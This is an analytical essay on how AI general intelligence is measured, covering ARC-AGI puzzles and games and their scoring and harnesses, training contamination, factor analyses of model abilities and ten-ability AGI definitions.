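An imperfect comparison can still be useful if its makers say where it falls short. *CogArena* (2026) tests AI agents on psychology experiments, using human baselines from earlier studies. Its makers calculated 24 of the 31 baselines in one part of the benchmark from the original participants' data. For visual recognition, they had to rely on published statistics, and their pictures are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would therefore probably beat the borrowed baseline, so it makes the agents' scores on that task look too good. The makers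 acknowledge this and plan to replace all the borrowed baselines by having people do the ten tasks on the same platform as the agents.

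## Whether skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks

Even a fair comparison on the bar exam can't show how well a model would do on an unfamiliar kind of task, because developers train models on a lot of legal text and many exams. Testing this requires tasks that nobody could have prepared for. The best-known attempt to provide them is the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. On its latest version, the best score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September.

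### A puzzle with its own rule

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured cells. Each puzzle has its own rule for turning one grid into another, and the test-taker must work out the rule from two to six examples. One rule, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), is to remove everything except the largest structure.

Suppose the rule in an invented puzzle is to keep only the largest object. The first example has a large red square, a short blue bar and a single green cell, and only the red square remains in the output. This could mean "keep whatever is red" or "keep the square". In the second example, the largest object is a yellow L-shape, and a small red square disappears, which rules out both guesses. The test-taker then has to produce the output for a new grid. This takes what psychologists call core knowledge,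 such as the idea that cells of one colour can form an object, but no schooling.

People need about 30 seconds on average to solve such a puzzle, according to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Computers did badly for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose in 2024, when researchers built systems that kept training during the test and OpenAI built models that reasoned at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, so people needed about five minutes. Scores on it also rose quickly. GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of it at $1.90 per task, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, while human participants received $5 per task and a fee for turning up. The blogger Alberto reports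 in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 was above 90% on both versions by mid-2026.

### Practising for a test of novelty

Every ARC puzzle has a new rule, but the format stays the same, so developers can train a model on the format. They can ask the model to invent more puzzles and solve them, use a program to check the solutions, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, nearly every puzzle in the official test would be similar to one the model had already solved. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with both early versions of the test, by accident or on purpose.

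ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, whose files use numbers for colours. The prompt mentioned neither the name of the test nor the meaning of the numbers, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 magenta, which is the correct code. Gemini 3 had therefore almost certainly been trained on ARC data, though we can't tell from this how many points it gained as a result.

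Training only on ARC puzzles can produce a high ARC score without general intelligence. Researchers at Cognizant, an IT company, trained a network of 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, only on ARC data. After about four hours on one graphics processor, it solved 76% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each. The network isn't generally intelligent, since it can't do anything except ARC puzzles. It solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, so its skill didn't carry over well even to harder puzzles in the same format.

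*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already objected that the puzzles are one narrow type of problem. Unlike most problems outside a test, each has a single correct solution, and solving it always means looking for the simplest rule that fits the examples.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The prompt for models is little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

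ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a game called ls20, in which the player has to move around a map and bring a symbol to another object that it matches. The symbol doesn't match at first, so the player has to transform it several times on the way. A new player knows none of this. She might press a key and see which object moves, notice later that the symbol has changed, and only then suspect that the change is relevant to winning. Random key presses win the first level once in 355 tries. Later levels combine what the player has learned, and ARC Prize rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries.

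The foundation also tried to limit how much practice could raise scores. Its designers avoided similarities with existing games. They also tested pairs of their own games, and treated a pair as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and use mostly different mechanics, and ARC Prize reports official scores for models on 55 of these.

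### How the scoring works

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took. For each completed level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)<sup>2</sup>

If people needed 10 actions to complete a level and the model takes 20, it scores (10/20)<sup>2</sup>, or 25%. If it takes 100, the formula gives 1%, but in practice ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model after five times the human number of actions, so this model would be stopped at 50 and get nothing for the level. A model that uses fewer actions than people can earn at most 115% on a level.

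Later levels are weighted more heavily. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so a model that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The score also depends on the number of actions, and a model that finishes the whole game with twice as many actions as people gets 25%. A model that took about 3.6 times as many actions as people could finish every game and still score 7.8%. The score is therefore not the share of games a model can solve, although Alberto reads GPT-5.6's 7.8% as fewer than one game in ten.

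Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for as long as its developer will pay for, because the amount of reasoning isn't counted in the score.

### What an average person scores

The "human actions" in the formula originally came from the second-best of about ten members of the public who tried each game for the first time, as The Decoder reported at the launch. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as one reason. In at least one level, an early choice that players had to make blindly could rule out the shortest route, so one lucky player could set a standard that skill alone couldn't reach.

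A model's score can depend heavily on which human player it is compared with. Suppose ten people complete a level in 20, 22, 26, 30, 35, 40, 46, 55, 70 and 90 actions, and a model takes 44. Against the second-best player, the model scores (22/44)<sup>2</sup>, or 25%. Against the median, which ARC Prize takes to be the slower of the two middle players, it scores (40/44)<sup>2</sup>, or 83%. ARC Prize put the actual effect of its changes at only half a percentage point, but models completed very few levels at that time.

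The new baseline still doesn't represent an average person, because it excludes everyone who didn't complete the level. In the public game dc22, 4 of 11 players reached the end, and the baseline for the last level comes from the third of those four.

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people finished each game, a condition for including it, not that a typical person finishes them all. On the 25 public games, the foundation's table lists 342 attempts, and 145 of them (42%) reached the end. For the five games with exactly ten attempts, the table also gives how many levels each player completed. Under the weighting rule, those players could have averaged at most 67%, even if all were as quick as the baseline. Many were slower, and the games used for official scores are harder, so an average person would probably score well below 67% on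 the official test. These data do not support Alberto's statement that humans reliably score above 90%.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The table lists the highest-scoring models of 2026 and some of their predecessors. The middle column shows scores with ARC Prize's standard set-up, and the last column shows scores with software that carries a model's reasoning over from one move to the next. OpenAI ran the test that produced the 38.3% score, and ARC Prize ran both tests of Astra.

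| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different set-ups. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the same set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for one generation of models. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both of Astra's results at the end of October. Academic groups can't easily repeat them because ARC Prize does not release the non-public games for general academic use. For this reason, *Schema*, an agent that researchers tested in September,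 played only the public games.

### What the harness changes

A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what information the model receives, what it retains and what it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarises older parts of the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

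| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Preserving Astra's reasoning made more difference than raising its effort setting. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% on the lowest setting, 34 points more than on the highest setting without preserved reasoning. It also cost less, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again after every move. Oddly, Astra's Standard scores were better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning writes its reasoning in the visible reply,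 which the harness carries forward.

A draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.9%. Live Science reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the shifting figures in the announcement to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes until the score peaks. For this benchmark, the two figures match two rows of ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI seems to have picked the best of six settings. The score in the worst setting was 96.7%.

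It is harder to say which harness is fairer. ARC Prize holds that the Standard harness provides everything a player needs and that a real AGI should be able to win with it. But people in the study could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. Someone who forgot it each time and had only a short note to go on would probably play badly too. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people set the baseline.

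Some harnesses give a model unfair help. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built one after seeing only three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concludes that the harness contained a strategy that worked for some games but not others. However, the two games also differ in difficulty. Six of 12 people finished tr87, while only 2 of 14 finished bp35, though most of the other 12 completed most of its levels.

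When OpenAI complained in July about GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). The Provider Adapter is acceptable under that rule. Critics object that rival developers have no access to it, which is a good reason not to use the 99.9% to rank companies but has little to do with whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

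### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In 2025, ARC Prize had written that action efficiency clearly separated people from AI, and had expected that even a model able to finish a game would need far more exploration than a person. Instead, leading models tend either to fail to work out a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. Brute-force programs still need many more actions. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 preview competition, which learned which clicks had any effect, used 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels.

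Astra's notes give some idea of how it keeps the number down. It wrote the rules and positions of a game in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of moves. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind, calls this a vindication. But he adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody knows yet how robust the ability is.

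The comparison of actions favours models in one way. Participants had 90 minutes and received $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for using few moves. For them, pressing a key to see what happened was often quicker than thinking it through. Astra's score was reduced by extra moves but not by extra thinking, so some of its lead may come from caution rather than faster learning. Still, it learned the games from about half as much interaction with them, which is the kind of difference the measure was designed to detect.

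People cost far less than Astra. ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, roughly 27 times as much. ARC Prize also suggests comparing the model's cost with that of the electricity a brain would use, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game. That comparison is lopsided because OpenAI's prices also cover hardware, staff and profit. Prices fall quickly, so even the factor of 27 reflects the 2026 market more than Astra's intelligence.

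### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but not AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation's games have a fixed format, deterministic rules and a definite way to win, so they leave out most of what makes the real world difficult. Chollet, who was one of the reviewers of the foundation's analysis before it was published, had said in the spring that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation's September verdict is consistent with that.

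Astra has beaten people at this kind of test, but that does not show that it meets the foundation's definition of AGI, which requires human efficiency at learning any skill a person can acquire. The 55 games are all of one kind and cover very few skills. When the foundation published its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra's result means the data no longer support that claim. But the foundation had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so this is arguably not a case of moving the goalposts.

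If the test's designers thought that a system without general intelligence would be unlikely to learn as efficiently as people, then by their own reasoning Astra's success is fairly strong evidence of general intelligence. They can add further requirements, such as the open-ended innovation they want to test next, but their failed prediction should also make them more confident that models can learn unfamiliar things.

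### New problems in a familiar field

Unsolved mathematical problems are novel in a different way, because their answers can't already be in the training data. OpenAI says that Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems. The software vendor MindStudio reports that Astra solved two problems from Epoch AI's collection of open questions left by Erdős. It scored 3%, so it left more than sixty of them unsolved.

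The value of such results depends on who has checked them. A formal proof, such as the one Astra verified for the Navier–Stokes problem, is better evidence than a company's claim because any outsider with the file can run it through a proof checker. Mathematicians then only have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. MindStudio still includes the caveat that Astra's two Erdős solutions must hold up.

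Even when a model correctly proves something new, the proof is limited evidence that skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks, because mathematics is one of the most familiar fields a model could work in. ARC Prize argues that reasoning models do well wherever the underlying model knows a lot about the field and a program can check its answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. On this account, a model could produce new theorems and still fail in a field it knew little about. ARC Prize exaggerates when it says that people's reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by what they know about a field, since a lawyer reasons better about contracts than about engines.

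Astra's success at the games is a problem for this account. The games provide exact feedback, because a level ends when the player wins, but their designers built them so that knowledge of any particular field would be useless. Either Astra can reason well without such knowledge, or its training somehow made the games familiar.

### Paid work

If Astra had become much better at unfamiliar tasks in general, we might expect it to have become better at office work too, but the evidence for this is weak. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of real workplace tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra. Other scores for this kind of work are also low. Astra scored 41.4% on business processes, and the best model in Kan and colleagues' tests scored 12%.

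These results count against the idea that the ARC-AGI-3 score measures a general ability that improves everything else, but they don't show that Astra can't learn. A person who is brilliant at unfamiliar games isn't a good accountant on her first day either, because accountancy requires knowledge of rules, clients and conventions that cleverness can't replace. She would stand out by how good she was after a month. These tests don't measure that, because they score a model on separate tasks rather than over weeks in the same job.

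Work also lacks the clear feedback of a game. When Astra completes a level, that is evidence that its theory of the rules was good enough. A client may say nothing until the project is finished and then complain that it answers the wrong question. For this kind of reason, Marcus expects models to have a lot of trouble with open-ended tasks and to do best where a program can check the answer. The low scores on agentic work fit his expectation, but without human results on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the difficulty is specific to models.

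### Whether training counts as experience

Chollet defines intelligence as skill divided by the sum of what a system already knew and what it experienced while learning. The ARC-AGI-3 score accounts only for experience, measured by the number of actions. It leaves out the model's prior knowledge, on the assumption that core knowledge is the only prior knowledge anyone can use in the games.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose a person and a model both master a new game, so that each has a skill of 1, and that the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both. The person starts with priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.4, which gives 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The model needs only half as much experience, 0.2. If its priors are also 0.2, its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5, and it is more intelligent than the person on this task. But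 if its developer had trained it on thousands of similar games, its priors might be 0.7. Its actions in the game would be the same, but its result would be 0.6 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.67, and the person would be ahead.

An objection to what the model learned in training has to be about practice on similar games, not just about its having read most of the internet. The formula counts only information that is relevant to the task, and a million pages of case law contain nothing about how to win ls20. People also start with relevant knowledge, since most adults have played video games and know that games have levels, that arrow keys move things and that a shrinking bar is usually a bad sign.

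The evidence here is thin. ARC Prize found signs of ARC data in Gemini 3 but reported no such check in its analysis of Astra. Developers had more than five months to train on the public games before Astra launched, and ARC Prize's software for running those games is open source. The private games are deliberately different, so copying solutions from the public ones would not be enough to do well on them, but training on a wide variety of invented games might be. Such training would give a model practice in learning new games. Whether that should count against the model is debatable, since a child who has played many different games also learns new ones faster.

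Anyone who equates general intelligence with broad performance can set this question aside. A model that can now learn unfamiliar games has that ability however it got it, just as a chess master who learned slowly is still a master. The objection about slow learning is therefore much weaker than it was in February, when Chen and his co-authors had no such result to cite. Defenders of the skill view can no longer say that models fail without familiar material, at least within a game. They can reasonably ask whether the games were unfamiliar to Astra, and whether learning a game in a few dozen moves shows much about the ability to learn a job.

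The scores also fit the view that models are intelligent in a non-human way. Few people would improve from 17.5% to 98% at the same games because of a change in how they kept notes, or learn new games faster than other people but do worse than their predecessor at office tasks.

Testing models on a kind of task that has no public examples before the official run could narrow the dispute about practice. Developers can produce many imitations of a task once they have seen its format, but without examples they would have to guess what to imitate.

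## Whether abilities go together in models as they do in people

GPT-6 Astra learned new games faster than people did, yet it ranked below its predecessor on office tasks. This would be surprising in a person, because people who are unusually good at one kind of mental test tend to be better than average at the others. If abilities go together in models too, a few high scores are good evidence of general intelligence. Otherwise, researchers have to test each ability separately to determine how general a model is.

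### The general factor in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. The usual measure of this is correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A single statistical factor, called the general factor or g, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's scores. Researchers have found this factor in many cultures, and also in dogs, deer and orangutans.

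A correlation of 0.5 is fairly loose. Someone who beats about 98% of people on one test will typically beat about 84% on another, and has roughly a one in eight chance of scoring below average on it. So a good mathematician may well have a mediocre memory, but very few have almost no memory.

The simplest model of g treats each score as the sum of two parts:

score on a test = loading × g + a part specific to that test

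The loading says how closely the test follows g. Since the specific parts are unrelated to each other, two tests correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a memory test 0.6. The model then predicts these correlations:

- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and memory: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
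- arithmetic and memory: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

The factor accounts for a share of the variance in each test equal to the square of that test's loading, which here gives 64%, 49% and 36%. The average is about 50%, at the upper end of what psychologists find in people.

Researchers know only the correlations and have to calculate the loadings from them. In the example, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is the vocabulary test's loading of 0.8. But three correlations can nearly always yield three loadings, so a good fit is not evidence for the model. A fourth test makes it possible to refute the model. If its loading is 0.5, its correlations with the other three should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, so 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 should all equal 0.168.

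Real scores depart from this pattern because some tests, such as two vocabulary tests, have more in common than g. Psychologists therefore add narrower factors. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the most widely used scheme, places g above about 16 broad abilities, such as visual processing and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), and places those above more than 80 narrow ones.

Even if a single factor fit the scores perfectly, that wouldn't show that one ability causes them all. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, unrelated mental processes. If there are 100 of these, and one test uses 60 and another 50, the tests will share about 30 by chance. Their correlation is then 30 ÷ √(60 × 50), or about 0.55, although nothing in the mind corresponds to g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, a well-established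 statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the pattern but isn't well established.

### The same analysis across models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of analysis on 29 models instead of people, using 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors, covering comprehension, the prediction of raw text, and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor because the sample was so small. The three factors also correlated with each other, so there could be a general factor above them, as in the human theory.

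Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, which they got by removing near-duplicates from 3,862 entries on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, and one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors that matched human abilities but found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

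By these figures, abilities go together more closely in models than in people. Part of the difference comes from the tests. A model doesn't get tired, so researchers can give it thousands of questions, which reduces the influence of luck on its score. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. In addition, nine of the 12 tests consisted of MMLU questions, and none tested spatial ability. People's scores also correlate more strongly when all the tests are verbal, at about 0.55 to 0.60.

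Later studies used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to the data behind the organisation's capabilities index. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had complete results on the five he used for his main analysis. In that analysis, the first component captured 90% of the variance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a single factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

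| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (one factor) |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 on | about 50% (first component) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (first component) |

Krakauer compares his 90% with the 40 to 60% that is typical for people, but part of the gap comes from using so few tests. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k. Five human tests with correlations of 0.475 would give (1 + 4 × 0.475) ÷ 5, or 58%, which is still much less than 90%.

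### Size, date and money

A strong factor across models may mostly reflect that some models are bigger and newer than others. Suppose three firms each sell a box containing a chess program, a translation program and a program for reading X-rays, written by separate teams. One firm spends $1 million on each program, the second $10 million and the third $100 million. The third firm's box will probably be the best at everything and the first firm's the worst. A factor analysis of the boxes would show a very strong general factor, even though none of the programs helps another.

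Language models differ in size at least as much as these budgets do. The models that Burnell and colleagues studied had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters, and the logarithm of size correlated with all three factors, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for text prediction. If size were the only thing the three factors had in common, it would take the place of g in the one-factor model, and the predicted correlation between any two factors would be the product of their correlations with size.

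| Pair of factors | Predicted from size alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Comprehension and text prediction | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning and text prediction | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Size alone could thus account for most of what the three abilities share. This estimate is rough, because with 29 models each of these correlations could easily be wrong by 0.2. In Ilić and Gignac's larger sample, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so other influences, such as the quantity and quality of the training data, could also matter.

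Release date has a similar effect. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, but it warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Krakauer tried to remove this effect by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. This is still high, but release date is only a proxy for what a developer spent. A small, cheap model and a huge one can come out in the same month, and the huge one will tend to be better at everything.

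Krakauer also thinks the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. He acknowledges that the later group contains only four models. Four models yield at most three components, so the first would capture at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. The newer models are also closer to each other in overall level, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks even if the abilities are as closely related as before.

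Krakauer's evidence that the general factor hid specialisation is weaker than it looks. Most correlations between benchmarks became negative when he removed the factor. But all five benchmarks had nearly the same weight in it, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. Five unrelated abilities would therefore show an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. It is more informative that competition mathematics stayed close to graduate science, and school arithmetic to coding.

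### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single underlying ability, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on each because customers want them all.

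The evidence for the contingent world comes from the second component in Epoch AI's analysis. Models with high values on this component do relatively well on tests in which they operate a computer, and relatively poorly on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this didn't also make its models of that time exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI calls the evidence weak.

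The reason abilities go together in models matters most for tasks that no developer has worked on. If the cause is a shared underlying ability, a model that does well in nine fields will probably do well in a tenth. But if abilities go together because developers trained models in each field, success in nine fields mainly shows that someone paid for training in those nine. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the general component of their benchmark scores, but it adds that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

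Whatever causes g in people, it predicts how well they do at school and at work, as well as on other tests. The studies of models compare benchmark scores only with each other, so they don't show that a general factor in models predicts anything beyond them.

### Why a factor across models leaves the single model open

Correlations describe differences between test-takers and ignore how high or low the scores are. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 100 in mathematics and 5, 6 and 7 in remembering earlier conversations, while people average 50 and 95. The correlation between the models' two scores is 1, so their mathematics scores can be used to predict which model has the best memory, but not whether that model's memory is close to the human average.

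If every model lacks an ability and scores 0 on the test for it, there are no differences to correlate, and the test drops out of the analysis. A general factor could therefore explain 100% of the variance even if every model completely lacked an ability that every healthy person has.

Researchers can study how abilities go together inside one model by interfering with its parts. Kim and colleagues did this by setting selected parameters to zero, and found that every benchmark they examined drew on more than one ability. Sometimes a model did better after they disabled an ability unrelated to the task. Researchers can also measure many abilities in the same model and compare each with the human level.

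### Ten abilities in GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* takes this approach with ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Each is worth 10% of the total score, and a well-educated adult scores 100%. The tasks are like those in intelligence tests, and most are easy for people.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
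| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
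| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 matches an educated adult in mathematics and in reading and writing, but scores zero on storing new memories. No ordinary adult has this profile. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also doesn't look like growth in one underlying ability, since seven scores rose and three stayed the same. GPT-4 scored zero on vision and hearing because the tested version couldn't process images or sound. OpenAI raised those two scores by adding image and sound input, which is how progress would happen if models' abilities could develop separately.

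The profile is now dated. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the definition's official website has no scores for later models. Anyone could work them out, because the definition lists tasks and lets assessors choose the questions and judge the answers. Two assessors might therefore give the same model different scores.

### What an average hides

The total of 57% is an ordinary average, so high scores make up for low ones. A system that scores 100 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth averages 90, as does a system that scores 90 in all ten. If the first system's missing ability is memory, it would have to relearn its job every day. The second system would be slightly worse than an educated adult at all ten abilities.

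*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes measures that penalise such gaps. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root of the product. The even system still scores 90 on this measure, but the uneven one scores 0 because a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the weak ability scored 10 instead of 0, the ordinary average would be 91 and the geometric mean about 79.

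The geometric mean belongs to a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

average = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) ÷ n)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it penalises low scores even more. Fourati's final measure is the mean of all these averages from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%.

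These figures depend on how zero scores are handled. GPT-5 scores 0 for storing memories, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number and reports 16%. Replacing it with 1% would give about 39%, and nobody could say which number is right for a system that can't do the task at all.

Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But the scales are unrelated, so the percentages could be close by chance. Later models scored above 90% on those puzzles, and no one has shown that their weakest abilities had caught up with the rest.

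A more basic difficulty is that people with disabilities might score 0 on one ability without lacking general intelligence. Someone blind from birth might get 0 for visual processing, and the geometric mean would then absurdly rate her general intelligence at 0 too. Someone with severe amnesia, who can no longer form lasting memories, might get 0 for storage. He may still reason and talk well, but he will find it hard to learn a new job or live alone. How much a zero matters depends on what else the system needs that ability for, and neither kind of average takes this into account.

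### Human categories for machines

One objection to scoring models on a list of human abilities is that the list settles the result in advance. An educated adult scores 100% by definition, so any system with a different pattern of abilities will look deficient. The scale also stops at the human level, so a model that proves new theorems gets the same 10 points for mathematics as a good student, and abilities that only machines have earn no points.

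According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the list leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, that appear in a standard version of the theory of human abilities. The omission makes sense for a test of minds rather than bodies, but it depends on someone's decision that vision and hearing belong to the mind and touch doesn't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that assessors also have discretion over several other decisions, including how to weight and combine the abilities.

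Doubling the weight of any one ability would leave GPT-5's overall score between 52% and 61%, but changing the method of combining the scores can lower it from 57% to 0%.

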